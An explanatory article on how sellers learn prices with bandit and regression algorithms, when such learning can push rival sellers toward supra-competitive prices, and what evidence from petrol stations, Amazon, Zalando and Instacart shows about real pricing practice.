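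Combining old test results with new ones can leave a seller worse off than ignoring the new ones. Suppose the seller tests $5 when demand is at its usual level, and 60% of visitors buy. Demand then rises by 15 percentage points at every price, and the seller tests $9, at which 45% buy. A straight line through the two results makes $11.50 look like the best price. The best price is now actually $8.50, and at $11.50 the seller earns about 68 cents less profit per visitor than it would at $8.50. If it had ignored the new test and stayed at $7.50, it would have earned only 7.5 cents less.

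The seller can't finish exploring in such a market. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a rule with logarithmic regret under stable demand must have regret of at least about T/log T when demand can shift. Such a rule keeps regret low when demand is stable because it rarely returns to a bad price. In the running example, the best possible rule for stable demand shows $5 to only about 43 of the 900,000 visitors between the hundred-thousandth and the millionth, or one in 21,000. If $5 became the best price, about 21,000 visitors might come before the seller tried it again.

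*High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity* (2023) concludes that a seller should test prices more often when demand shifts than when it is stable, because tests from before a change no longer add to what it knows. But a seller may decide that keeping up with the changes costs too much. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999) finds that a seller behaving optimally either experiments heavily and tracks demand well, or experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually confines itself to part of the price range.

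#### Forgetting and restarting

A seller can forget old data gradually, by giving recent sales more weight, or abruptly, by using only data from the most recent visitors. The seller whose profit at $7 suddenly fell averaged over its whole record, so it needed 7,500 visitors to see that $5 had become better. If it had averaged over only the last 1,000 visitors, it would have needed about 600 and lost $180 instead of $2,250.

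This speed makes the seller's estimates less precise. If it divides those 1,000 visitors equally between $7 and $9, the measured difference in profit has a standard error of 18 cents, more than the true gap of 15 cents. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reviews experiments in which UCB with a sliding window did slightly better than UCB with gradual discounting, and both had much lower regret than plain UCB1 or rules like Exp3 when rewards changed.

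In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi work out how much old data a seller should discard when demand is a straight line whose height and slope can change over time. They limit the sum of the squared changes in those two numbers and prove that regret over T periods must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). The hardest case has many small changes. For example, leaving out constants, demand might change 100 times in a million periods, once every 10,000 periods. The seller loses about 100 periods' profit with each change, whether by running tests to detect it or by failing to notice it. The total loss is about 10,000 periods' profit, compared with 1,000 under stable demand.

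Their moving-window rule matches this growth rate. With a million visitors, the seller could show each of two test prices to one visitor in 200 and estimate demand from the tests among the last 40,000 visitors. If the test prices are $5 and $9 and the best price is near $7.50, these tests would cost about $3,190, compared with about $900 for the fixed cycles that suit stable demand. Keskin and Zeevi point out that a seller in a changing market collects more data in total but should rely on less of it at any one time.

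Sudden changes lose the seller less profit than gradual ones, because the seller can detect them. If the share who buy at $5 jumps from 60% to 75%, the seller can detect the jump at two standard errors by comparing 76 visitors before the change with 76 after it. Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% would take about 19,100 visitors on each side. When every change is larger than some known minimum, the seller in Keskin and Zeevi's model tests at regular intervals and discards all earlier data if sales at a test price differ too much from before. Regret then grows at about √T × log T, almost as slowly as under stable demand.

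That seller has to know in advance that changes will be sudden. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) removes this requirement for a broad family of demand models, including straight lines and S-shaped logit curves. Its seller usually charges the price that looks best, but also runs tests of many different lengths at random times, with short tests more common than long ones. The lengths vary because short tests detect large jumps quickly, while detecting small shifts takes longer tests. If the results don't fit the current demand model, the seller discards that model and starts again.

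Jiang and Zhao prove that this method comes within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible regret for either kind of change, even though the seller doesn't know which kind it faces or how much demand will change. If a million visitors arrive during ten stable stretches of demand, regret is on the order of 3,200 visitors' revenue, again ignoring constants. The analysis assumes the changes come from outside, so it doesn't cover a rival whose prices respond to the seller's own.

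### When trying a price is expensive

A web shop can change a price in seconds, but managers may allow only a few changes. In *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang give a pricing rule for a seller who has a finite list of possible demand curves and can change the price at most m times. The rule's regret grows like the logarithm applied m times to T, the number of visitors. For a million visitors, this repeated logarithm is about 13.8 with one price change, 2.6 with two and 1 with three.

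With one price change, the seller has to keep testing until its chance of picking the wrong demand curve is about 1/T, which takes about log T visitors. With two, it can end the first test after about log log T visitors, when the chance of error is about 1/log T. It then charges the next log T or so visitors the price that looks best. The seller loses little profit on average from a mistake here, and seeing whether these visitors buy makes its final choice much safer. The method works only if the curves predict different sales at the prices the seller charges.

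A seller therefore needs few price changes when demand is stable and it already knows a good deal about the shape of that demand. The seller who lost $320 by testing $5 and then $9 on 250 visitors each changed its price only twice. In a drifting market, the same two tests could lead the seller to the mistaken price of $11.50.

The seller can also change its price less often by grouping its tests. Keskin and Zeevi's moving-window rule shows each test price to one visitor at a time, so a seller using it would change its price about 15,000 times over a million visitors. They also describe a schedule for a seller that knows how much demand may change. If that seller showed one test price to 200 visitors in a row and the other to the next 200, then kept its price fixed for the next 39,600, it would run the same number of tests with about 75 price changes.

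Late sales figures also raise the cost. Suppose a shop has 700 visitors a week and sees its sales only on Sundays. If it charges $5 for a week, it loses $315 compared with charging $7 before it learns anything. If it saw each visitor's decision immediately and dropped $5 after 165 visitors, it would lose only $74. The shop can limit the loss by dividing each week's visitors among the three prices, so that about 233 see $5, at a cost of $105. Thompson sampling divides visitors among prices without special planning, because it makes a new draw for each one. With UCB, the shop would charge almost everyone the same price until new figures arrived.

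But showing customers different prices on the same day can annoy them. Suppose a regular customer visits 12 times a year and brings in $2.25 each time, or $27 in all. Showing that customer $9 instead of $7 costs 15 cents on the visit itself. If one customer in a hundred finds out that others paid $7 and stays away for a year, the test costs another 27 cents on average. The shop won't see this in its test results, because the loss comes from visits that never take place.

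Smaller price differences are less likely to offend customers, and in Jiang and Zhao's method the test prices stay close to the price that looks best. But if the shop tests prices 50 cents apart instead of $4 apart, it needs 64 times as many visitors to measure the slope of a demand line with the same precision.

### Products that fit the model

Fresh food fits the bandit model badly because stock left over today affects what the shop can sell tomorrow, demand changes with the season, and shoppers return often enough to remember prices. Keskin, Li and Song model both the stock and the changes in demand in *Data-driven Dynamic Pricing and Ordering with Perishable Inventory in a Changing Environment*. On data from a supermarket chain, their method did significantly better than the chain's past decisions. A seller of such products can therefore still learn by trying prices, but needs more than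 an ordinary bandit rule.

Consumer loans fit the bandit model better in some ways, because a bank that quotes each applicant a separate interest rate can test different rates without displaying them side by side. But demand for loans changes with the economy, and the bank doesn't know how much a loan has earned until the borrower repays it.

Inexpensive digital goods that people buy once, such as a song or a simple app, come closest to meeting all three premises. The seller can't run out, buyers have no later purchase to bargain over, and few people will wait a week to save a dollar. The seller also needs enough visitors to finish a test before demand changes. Telling $7 from $9 takes about 5,860 visitors, or 59 days at 100 visitors a day and about 14 hours at 10,000.

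## When rival sellers are learning too

Even a song or a simple app may compete with another seller's product, and that seller may be testing prices as well. The profit from charging $7 then depends on what the rival charges that day, which depends on what the rival has learned. A bandit rule treats each price as an arm with a fixed average profit, but when a rival is learning, that average changes, partly because of the seller's own choices.

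### Competitive and supra-competitive prices

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, use a simple market with two sellers and no unit cost. Each seller's average sales per period are

2.5 − p + 0.4q

where p is its own price in dollars and q is the rival's. Raising its own price by a dollar loses the seller one unit, and a one-dollar increase in the rival's price brings it 0.4 units.

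A seller that knew its rival's price, q, would earn most by charging 1.25 + 0.2q. If both sellers price this way, they both end up charging $1.5625. This is the competitive price, because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Any higher price is supra-competitive. If the two sellers chose one price to maximize their joint profit, they would charge about $2.08.

The table shows one seller's profit per period when each seller can charge only the competitive price, rounded to $1.56, or the joint-profit price.

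| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival charges $1.56 | Profit if the rival charges $2.08 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.56 | $2.44 | $2.77 |
| $2.08 | $2.17 | $2.60 |

Whatever the rival does, the seller earns more at $1.56. But both sellers earn more if they both charge $2.08 than if they both charge $1.56. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

A seller with bandit feedback sees only its own price and profit, so its average profit at $2.08 mixes periods when the rival charged $1.56 with periods when the rival charged $2.08. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the seller's, the averages for both prices contain the same mix, and $1.56 has the higher average. If the two sellers tend to charge the same price at the same time, the seller's results for each price come mostly from periods when the rival charged that price too. The average can then be higher at $2.08, even though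 the seller would earn more by undercutting its rival.

Regret also becomes a poor guide to profit. When both sellers charge $2.08, either could earn $2.78 by moving alone to $1.67, so each has a regret of 17 cents per period. When both charge the competitive price, each has zero regret but earns 16 cents less than at $2.08. Wu and Zeevi therefore also report how much of the gap between competitive and joint-maximum profit a seller captures.

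### Identical rules that move together

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study two sellers that use bandit algorithms to set prices in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither seller knows it has a rival. Whether they end up charging the high price depends largely on how random their algorithms are.

Suppose both sellers use the same UCB rule, which charges the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for uncertainty, and profits contain no noise. The rule tries each price once before repeating any, and picks the first at random. One seller starts at $2.08 and earns $2.17, while the other starts at $1.56 and earns $2.77. In the second period they swap prices, and so swap profits. Both now have the same record, so they charge the same price as each other in every later period.

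From then on, each seller earns $2.44 whenever it charges $1.56 and $2.60 whenever it charges $2.08. After five periods at each price, the average profit is $2.51 at $1.56 and $2.52 at $2.08, so the higher price now has the higher average. The $2.77 from undercutting appears only once in each seller's record, so its effect on the average keeps shrinking. Douglas and colleagues prove that two such UCB sellers always come to favor the high price if the bonus is large enough. They prove the same for any two identical rules that try both prices and contain no randomness.

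The sellers don't have to match prices every time for $2.08 to look better. Douglas and colleagues measure synchronicity, the share of a seller's periods at a given price in which the rival charged the same price. If synchronicity is the same for both prices in the example, it must exceed about 79%.

They also simulated UCB sellers that were not identical, with payoffs drawn at random. When the sellers had bonuses of different sizes, 41.3% of 73,000 games ended with both favoring the high price. When one seller started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 games ended that way. Small changes in the payoffs or the bonuses could change the result, so knowing that both sellers use UCB would not be enough to predict it.

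Random tests break the link between the sellers' choices. Suppose both sellers use epsilon-greedy, favor $2.08 and pick a price at random in 10% of periods. Each then charges $1.56 in 5% of periods. The rival is usually still charging $2.08 then, so these tests earn an average profit of $2.75, compared with $2.58 from charging $2.08. The seller's average for $1.56 rises until it overtakes its average for $2.08. Douglas and colleagues prove that two epsilon-greedy sellers with constant testing rates never settle on the high price in the long run. The result extends to other rules that always keep some chance of charging each price, as long as those chances eventually stabilize.

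If the sellers test less and less, the market can end up at either price. Suppose both charge random prices for a fixed number of periods and then commit to whichever price did better. For the payoffs in the table, an approximate formula by Douglas and colleagues puts the chance that both prefer $2.08 at about 20% after ten test periods and 0.03% after 50. A longer test lowers that chance because the sellers' independent choices are less likely to match in an unusually large share of periods.

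More testing doesn't always have this effect. Suppose two epsilon-greedy sellers start with random prices, slowly reduce their testing and come to favor $1.56. Their average profit at that price falls towards $2.44, because the rival now usually charges $1.56 too. Their average at $2.08 still depends mainly on early tests. Under Douglas and colleagues' approximation, the rival matched the high price in about a quarter of those tests, which gives an average of about $2.28, so the sellers stay at $1.56. If both earned less than $2.28 there, they would return to $2.08, find that it now earned $2.60, and stay, so early competition can lead to high prices later.

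### The role of noise

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) first found the result for UCB by simulating two UCB sellers facing linear demand. According to Bichler and colleagues, the sellers reached supra-competitive prices when the noise in their profits was small enough, because their exploration was correlated. With more noise, one seller may by chance earn a low profit at $2.08 and drop that price while the other keeps trying it. Their records then differ, so they choose different prices next.

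In the running example, average profit differs by only 15 cents between $7 and $9. That gap is small compared with the noise in the profit from a single visitor, so two shops that run identical software and learn from one visitor at a time would soon have different records. If each shop updated its rule only after 10,000 visitors, the standard deviation of its average profit would be about 3 cents, and the two could keep choosing the same prices for much longer.

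Douglas and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a market with 100 possible prices between 0 and 10 and a competitive price of 3. Without noise, two identical UCB sellers learned to charge the highest possible price. With noise, their prices were generally lower than those of sellers that tested at random and then committed to a price. Epsilon-greedy sellers tended to stay near the competitive price.

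### Comparing prices against the same rival

A seller avoids the false comparison if it judges all its prices against the same rival prices. Bichler and colleagues study a class of rules that do this, which they call mean-based. These rules are defined by each price's average profit over all past periods, including what the price would have earned when the seller charged something else. A mean-based rule has very little chance of charging a price whose average is clearly lower than another price's, and that chance shrinks to zero over time. UCB and epsilon-greedy average only over the periods in which the seller charged the price.

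If the rival has always charged $2.08, a price of $1.56 would have earned the seller an average profit of $2.77 over all periods, and a price of $2.08 would have earned $2.60, so undercutting looks better even if the seller has rarely tried it. A seller with full feedback could observe these averages. Exp3 estimates them from bandit feedback using its weighted credits, and some versions of it are mean-based.

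The two-seller market shows why such rules lead to competitive prices. Suppose both sellers can charge from $0.50 to $2.50. The best reply to any price in that range lies between $1.35 and $1.75. So whatever the rival charges, a price above $1.75 earns less than $1.75 would, and a price below $1.35 earns less than $1.35 would. Both sellers gradually stop charging prices below $1.35 or above $1.75. Once they have, the best replies lie between $1.52 and $1.60, and after another round between about $1.55 and $1.57. The range keeps shrinking toward $1.5625.

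Bichler and colleagues prove that this elimination happens almost surely if every seller uses a mean-based rule and has a finite list of prices. In symmetric markets with linear demand, logit demand or buyers who all choose the cheapest seller, the sellers end up charging the competitive price or a listed price very near it. The proof holds even if sellers enter at different times and profits are noisy, provided that the noise is bounded and independent from period to period. It doesn't establish how long convergence takes. In simulations, a mean-based rule with full feedback reached competitive prices within a few periods, while mean-based Exp3 took noticeably longer because its only feedback was the profit at the price charged.

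The proof covers few of the bandit rules that a seller would want to use. The known mean-based versions of Exp3 reduce their exploration so slowly that Bichler and colleagues call them impractical. The researchers therefore also simulated epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling, a faster version of Exp3 and a version of UCB. Each pair of sellers chose among 21 prices over 250,000 periods, in five markets with different costs and demand. Every combination ended at or close to the competitive price except UCB against itself, which produced high prices on average but varied greatly between runs. UCB raised prices much less when there were more than three sellers.

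That variation is consistent with the proof that two UCB sellers always settle on the high price, because the proof covers only the case of two possible prices. If the sellers try those two prices in opposite orders, each tries the high price against the low one and the low price against the high one, so their records match. With 21 prices in random order, one seller may try its fifth price against the rival's twelfth, while the rival tries its own fifth price against a different price. Their records then differ after one pass through the list, so the sellers won't necessarily move together.

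### Leaving the rival out of the demand line

A seller that fits a demand line can make a similar mistake. Wu and Zeevi call a seller oblivious if it models its sales using only its own price, and informed if it also includes rivals' prices. Both kinds of seller refit their line after every period, calculate the price that looks best and add a small random change to keep learning.

In their two-seller market, the true slope of demand is −1, since a one-dollar price increase loses one unit. Apart from noise, an oblivious seller estimates it as

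−1 + 0.4r

where r measures how the two prices have moved together. If r is 0.5, the rival's price has typically been 50 cents further above its average for each dollar by which the seller's own price was above its average. The seller then wrongly credits the sales it gained from the rival's higher price to the weak effect of its own. The table shows where prices can settle if r is the same for both sellers.

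| r | Estimated slope | Price at which both can settle | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | $1.25 | $2.19 |
| −0.5 | −1.2 | $1.39 | $2.31 |
| 0 | −1.0 | $1.56 | $2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | $1.79 | $2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | $2.08 | $2.60 |

In every row, the seller's line correctly predicts its sales at the price it charges, so the seller can get stuck at that price, as a greedy seller without rivals can. Here the sellers' past prices determine r, which can take any value in between, so the possible outcomes form a continuum.

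Random price changes reduce r because they vary each seller's price independently of the rival's. But if the changes shrink too quickly, shared movements in the two prices continue to affect the estimates. Wu and Zeevi prove that when oblivious sellers explore at about the square-root rate that suits a lone seller, each seller's average price converges, but to a level that depends on chance. In three simulations with identical settings, prices ended near $1.56, near $2.08 and in between.

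In further simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their exploration at the same rate. When one explored much more than the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. The seller whose price varies more can accurately estimate how its own price affects its sales, because the rival's small price changes account for little of the change in those sales. It learns to charge its best reply, while the other seller generally keeps losing profit every period. Each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival, and Wu and Zeevi argue that this pushes both towards random price changes that never shrink.

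With such lasting exploration, oblivious sellers' estimates converge to the true slope and their prices vary around $1.5625. If a seller keeps adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 30 cents from the price it estimates to be best, it permanently loses an average of 3 cents per period and earns about $2.41. The proof of convergence requires exploration to be strong compared with the rivals' effect on demand, but simulated markets converged even when they fell far short of that condition.

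An informed seller can separate the effect of its own price from that of its rival's, so it can reduce its random price changes over time and still learn the true demand line. In Wu and Zeevi's model, it predicts the rival's next price from the average of the rival's past prices. Against an oblivious seller that keeps exploring, the informed seller earns about $2.44 per period in the long run, while the oblivious seller earns $2.41. Both charge about the same average price, but the informed seller earns more because it can stop making random price changes that reduce its profit.

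Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller should account for its rivals' prices. This conclusion assumes that oblivious sellers keep exploring. Two oblivious sellers that explored little and happened to settle near $2.08 would earn about $2.60 each, more than two informed sellers would each earn. Wu and Zeevi consider that outcome fragile because it tends to require both sellers to explore similarly, and either one can gain by exploring more.

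### When sellers stop testing

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study oblivious sellers that don't keep exploring. Each seller begins with a history of random prices, chosen independently of its rivals' prices. These could come from an experiment or from managers who set prices before the firm adopted software. The seller then charges whatever price looks most profitable on a demand line fitted to its data.

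Suppose both sellers in Wu and Zeevi's market begin with prices averaging $1.20. Their early prices are unrelated, so the correlation r is zero, and each seller first moves to its best reply, $1.49. Because both prices rose at the same time, each seller sells more than its own price increase would suggest and concludes that buyers care less about price than they do. Both sellers then raise their prices again, which strengthens the correlation that caused the mistake.

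Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation lasts. With enough initial data and time, final prices are above the competitive level if all sellers start above their best replies to their rivals' average prices, or all start below them. Starting averages of $1.80 and $2.00 meet this condition, because the best replies are $1.65 and $1.61. Averages of $1.40 and $2.00 don't, because the first seller starts below its best reply and the second starts above its own. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages meet the condition.

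They also calculate how high prices go when both sellers start from the same average and their early prices vary very little. In this market, sellers that start below $1.5625 or above $2.08 end up at $2.08, and sellers that start between those prices stay where they are. Starting too low can therefore lead to the highest final price. Larger random differences in the early prices bring the final price closer to the competitive price, because each seller learns more about the effect of its own price.

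Baek and colleagues simulated rentals in Boston to see whether this could happen in a more realistic market. They used survey data on 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households, and treated each rental as a separate firm. After 50 periods of random prices and 450 periods of estimated ones, the median rent was above its competitive level for most starting points. Rents rose most when the early prices were close together and far from competitive levels.

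Baek and colleagues chose the landlords' costs so that the rents in the data would be competitive, then simulated a particular pricing method. The rise in simulated rents therefore comes from that method, and doesn't show that Boston landlords charge rents above the competitive level.

### Why the results conflict

Bichler and colleagues find that lasting high prices are rare among sellers that use bandit algorithms, while Baek and colleagues find that simple pricing rules produce them across a wide range of conditions. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

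| Sellers | Testing | Long-run prices |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bandits without randomness or noise, two prices | Always at the same time | High |
| Epsilon-greedy | Independent and constant | Competitive |
| Epsilon-greedy | Independent but fading | Either |
| Mean-based rules | Judge all prices against the same rival prices | Competitive or very close |
| Oblivious sellers with a demand line | Independent and constant | Competitive |
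| Oblivious sellers with a demand line | Fading, or only at the start | Anywhere in a range, often high |
| Informed sellers with a demand line | Independent but fading | Competitive |

Differences in how sellers test prices explain most of the conflict. Baek and colleagues point out that other studies also find competitive prices when oblivious sellers keep testing independently, unless something else links the sellers. Wu and Zeevi likewise treat Baek and colleagues' result as a case where too little exploration leaves many outcomes possible.

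How long real sellers would keep testing remains in dispute. Wu and Zeevi expect competition to force oblivious sellers to continue. But constant testing is wasteful for a seller that believes demand is stable, and an oblivious seller has no demand model that would show otherwise. If it follows the usual advice for a lone seller and gradually tests less, prices can settle above the competitive level.

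The theorems also describe the long run, so a proof that sellers will eventually compete doesn't establish what buyers pay in the meantime. Epsilon-greedy sellers that start out favoring the high price may need many periods to correct their averages, especially if they rarely test other prices.

### Software that responds to rivals' past prices

Software can also keep prices high by making its own price depend on what rivals charged before. In simulations by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), two sellers used Q-learning, with past prices as the state, and each learned to punish the other for undercutting it. A seller that expects to be punished has a reason to keep its price high, because a cut would reduce its later profit. A bandit rule can't take that later loss into account. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that the sellers in those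 simulations had to learn 3,375 separate values and took about a million periods. Frick's newer algorithm, which also learns about similar prices from each result, can reach such an outcome in about 50,000 periods. In 36% of the cases tested, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Neither set of simulations included random demand.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from petrol stations in Germany. Bichler and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues (2024) in which margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change at stations with no local competitor. Frick adds that margins did not change significantly when only one of two neighboring stations adopted the software, and that when both did, the increase built up over a couple of years.

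This pattern suggests that the software affected competition. If it had only helped each station find a better price for its own customers, margins should also have risen at stations without a local rival. But we can't tell from margins how the software chose prices. The stations might have tested prices at the same time, left each other out of their demand estimates or learned to punish price cuts. Programmers might also have written a rule for the software to follow a neighbor's price.

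The timing doesn't settle the question either. Prices at these stations changed about once an hour. At that pace, a million periods would take about 114 years, and the 50,000 that Frick's algorithm needs would take nearly six, which is still slower than the increase in margins in the data. In the Boston simulations, most of the rise came within 50 periods after the initial tests. Sellers that ignore their rivals could therefore have raised margins within two years, but so could a rule that matched the price at the station across the road.

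## What pricing software records and whether sellers experiment

Petrol stations' margins can't show whether their pricing software tested prices. To learn from a test, a pricing system needs a record of what each price earned. Amazon publicly describes the data it sends to the programs that set prices for sellers on its marketplace. Those sellers get somewhat more than bandit feedback, which covers only the results of the prices they tried, but part of the data arrives late.

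### What an Amazon seller receives

The basic record is a sales and traffic report. *Data available through the Amazon Selling Partner API*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, lists its contents as units ordered, revenue, page views and "buy box percentage", with totals for each product by day, week or month. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon puts one seller's offer in the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button on the product page. The buy box percentage is the share of page views on which a seller's offer appeared there.

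| Data | How soon they arrive | What they add to the profit at the current price |
|---|---|---|
| Own units sold and revenue | Daily totals, every 24 hours | Nothing, because the seller calculates profit from them |
| Visits and page views | Daily totals, every 24 hours | The share of visitors who bought |
| Share of views with own offer in the Buy Box | Daily totals, every 24 hours | Whether fewer people saw the offer |
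| Own stock | When the quantity changes | Whether a stock-out cut sales short |
| The 20 cheapest offers for the product | When one changes, or in batches of five or ten minutes | A possible reason for a change in own sales |
| Price likely to win the Buy Box | On request | The effect of an untried price on display |

The 24-hour figure for the delay comes from Daasity, whose software collects these reports for sellers. Amazon's *Notifications API v1 Use Case Guide* describes the stock notice. According to Amazon's *Notification Type Values*, the prices in the notice about rivals include shipping, and the notice also covers prices at other retailers. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* lists the batches as an option.

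The Buy Box percentage helps a seller interpret a fall in sales. Suppose a seller charges $7 on a day with 200 page views, holds the Buy Box for half of them and makes 45 sales. The next day it charges $9 and again gets 200 views, but holds the Buy Box for only 20% of them and makes 12 sales. Bandit feedback would show only that profit fell from $225 to $84. If every sale goes through the Buy Box, the seller can also work out that 45% of those who saw its offer bought at $7 and 30% at $9. The higher price would have reduced sales by 15 even if the seller had kept the Buy Box for half the views, and the drop to 20% reduced them by another 18.

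Amazon also provides a "featured offer expected price", the price at or below which it expects to give the seller the Buy Box. According to Amazon's *SP-API Release Notes*, software can request this figure for a particular location. Unlike with bandit feedback, the seller learns something about a price it hasn't charged, but only whether Amazon expects to feature the offer. The seller still has to charge the price to find out how many people would buy.

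Profit also depends on costs, and the seller has to enter its own cost for the goods in the software. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, gives Amazon's fee for most product categories in the mid-2010s as 15% of the sale price. For the product that costs $2, that fee would raise the best price from $7.50 to about $7.68. Returns delay the profit figure. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, by Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), calls returns the primary cost consideration for fashion sold online. The system it describes, at the retailer Zalando, uses forecasts of return rates to set prices.

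The delays make it easier to follow rivals than to learn from buyers. A seller can learn a rival's price within minutes, but it receives visit counts as daily totals. If it raises its price from $7 to $9 at noon, it can match each order to the price at the time, but it can't tell how many visitors saw each price. The average selling price in the report doesn't help because it is the day's revenue divided by the day's units, as the data firm Openbridge explains. Amazon's *Analytics Reports* describes hourly visit counts, available after about 65 to 115 minutes, but those go to vendors, the firms that sell their goods wholesale to Amazon and let Amazon set the retail price.

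### Software that follows a rule

Much pricing software doesn't need a record of how buyers respond to prices. Its owner chooses a rule, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival but never below a floor, and the software applies it whenever a rival's price changes. Other software uses past sales to estimate how demand responds to price, and only this kind has to balance exploration and exploitation.

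Chen and colleagues tried to measure how common automated pricing was on Amazon. In 2014 and 2015 they recorded the sellers and prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, for about four months in all. They couldn't see which software a seller used, so they looked for prices that moved with one of three targets: the lowest rival price, the second lowest, or Amazon's own. A seller counted as automated if its price had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a target and changed at least 20 times.

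By that test, 543 sellers used automated pricing. They made up only 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those that had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. The researchers detected them on 513 products (31% of the total). The number of sellers detected depends heavily on the cut-off, since a cut-off of ten price changes gives 918.

The method finds sellers that closely track a rival's price. It would probably miss a bandit rule that chose its own test prices, because such a rule would have little reason to track a rival so closely. The figures also imply that nearly 900 sellers changed a price at least 20 times without tracking any of the targets. Some of them may have used learning software, but others may have changed their prices by hand or followed a target that the researchers didn't check.

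Frequent price changes are poor evidence of exploration, because a price that follows a rival's can change many times a day and still reveal little about demand. A seller that always matches its rival never observes how its sales respond when only its own price changes, and it can underestimate buyers' response to price, as Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers do.

A comparable count for 2025 or 2026 doesn't seem to exist. In 2025, Bichler and colleagues still relied on Chen and colleagues' estimate from these data that sellers used pricing algorithms for roughly one third of the best-selling products on Amazon. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) also relied on that estimate when describing such software as widespread there. Bichler and colleagues add a press report that the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes by 2018, but that figure doesn't separate fixed rules from learning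 either. They mention many practical guides to pricing with bandits, which suggests that sellers are interested but doesn't show how many use bandits. They also find little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning, the method in most simulations of algorithmic collusion.

### Firms that don't explore

The limited evidence on pricing practice suggests that many firms explored little or not at all. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 2003 report by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, which found that greedy pricing was common in many industries and that few pricing executives ran price experiments. They also cite 2010 work by the pricing specialist Robert Phillips, who found that consumer lenders seldom experimented.

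Lenders had enough customers to test on. According to Keskin and Zeevi, a commercial bank receives hundreds of loan requests a day. At 300 a day, a bank would need about 20 days to collect the 5,860 answers needed to tell $7 from $9 in the running example. But both sources are old, and Keskin and Zeevi quote no percentages from them, so we can't tell from this evidence how many firms avoid experiments today.

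Dubé and Misra found a 55% gain in profit from a single better price, which suggests that firms that never test prices may be giving up a lot.

Zalando shows that a firm can learn from a huge amount of data and still not explore. During sales campaigns its system forecasts how many units of each article it would sell at each discount, then chooses the discount with the highest value of

long-term profit + α × revenue during the campaign

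where α is a weight that managers set, and revenue is net of returns and tax. Nothing in this formula rewards a discount for what it might reveal about demand. Birr and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't explicitly model uncertainty about demand, so it has no means of favouring an article whose response to discounts is poorly known. In effect it is greedy pricing with a far richer demand model than a straight line.

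Zalando may be less likely than a shop with one product to settle on a poor price because it has too little data on other prices. The company prices about 600,000 products at a time, at many different discounts, and sales events take up around 35% of the year. Its forecasts can therefore draw on a lot of price variation without deliberate experiments. But discounts are deepest when shoppers are already looking for bargains, so the forecasting model has to separate the effect of a discount from that of the sales event.

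### Price tests in the field

Some sellers vary prices to learn about demand. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang used their pricing rule for sellers who can change prices only a few times at Groupon, an online marketplace for discounted deals, and reported a significant effect on revenue and bookings. The test is close to the theory because the rule chooses early prices partly to learn which of several demand curves is true.

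Zalando's experiments compared two ways of setting prices. In 23 tests across 12 European markets in 2023 and 2024, the company priced half of the articles with its earlier, partly manual method and the other half with discounts from its new system. The tests lasted between four and ten days and covered 6.2 million articles, counting each article once for every test it was in. Under the new system, profit was 6% higher, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%. Revenue was 2.2% higher, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. In Germany, profit was 16.7% higher.

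These results measure the advantage of a better forecast and a clearer objective over the old method. They provide little evidence about the value of exploration, because neither group of articles had prices chosen in order to learn from them.

Birr and colleagues assigned articles rather than customers to the two groups to avoid price discrimination, so all shoppers in a market could see the same price for the same shoe. The statistical drawback is that a shopper may switch from an article in one group to a similar one in the other. The company limited this switching by keeping similar articles in the same group.

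#### Instacart

A seller that shows different prices to different customers can measure demand for each product more directly, but it risks a public reaction like the one Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, faced in December 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), an investigation with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union, compared the prices shown to 437 volunteers in four cities who put the same groceries from the same store into their online carts at the same time. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some had as many as five. Engadget's *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items* reports that the gap between an item's highest and lowest price averaged 13% and reached 23%.

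Instacart replied that these were ordinary A/B tests and that they helped retailers decide where to lower prices for everyone. It said the prices didn't respond to demand and nobody used personal data to set them. According to CBS (2025), the company said ten retailers were running such tests in its app.

If that account is right, the tests were a textbook form of exploration. When the price a shopper sees doesn't depend on who they are or when they arrive, a difference in sales between two prices reflects only demand and chance. But shoppers objected to seeing different prices for the same item at the same moment, which was what made the tests informative. Consumer Reports (2025) started a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general to investigate. Instacart ended the tests on December 22, less than two weeks later, and Fortune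 quotes its admission that they had left "some people questioning the prices they see".

The dispute reached an international audience in February 2026, when Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented the findings in *Same Cart Different Price* to a United Nations working group on consumer protection in e-commerce. Their volunteers recorded prices but didn't buy anything, so the study can't show what the retailers learned or how much profit they made.

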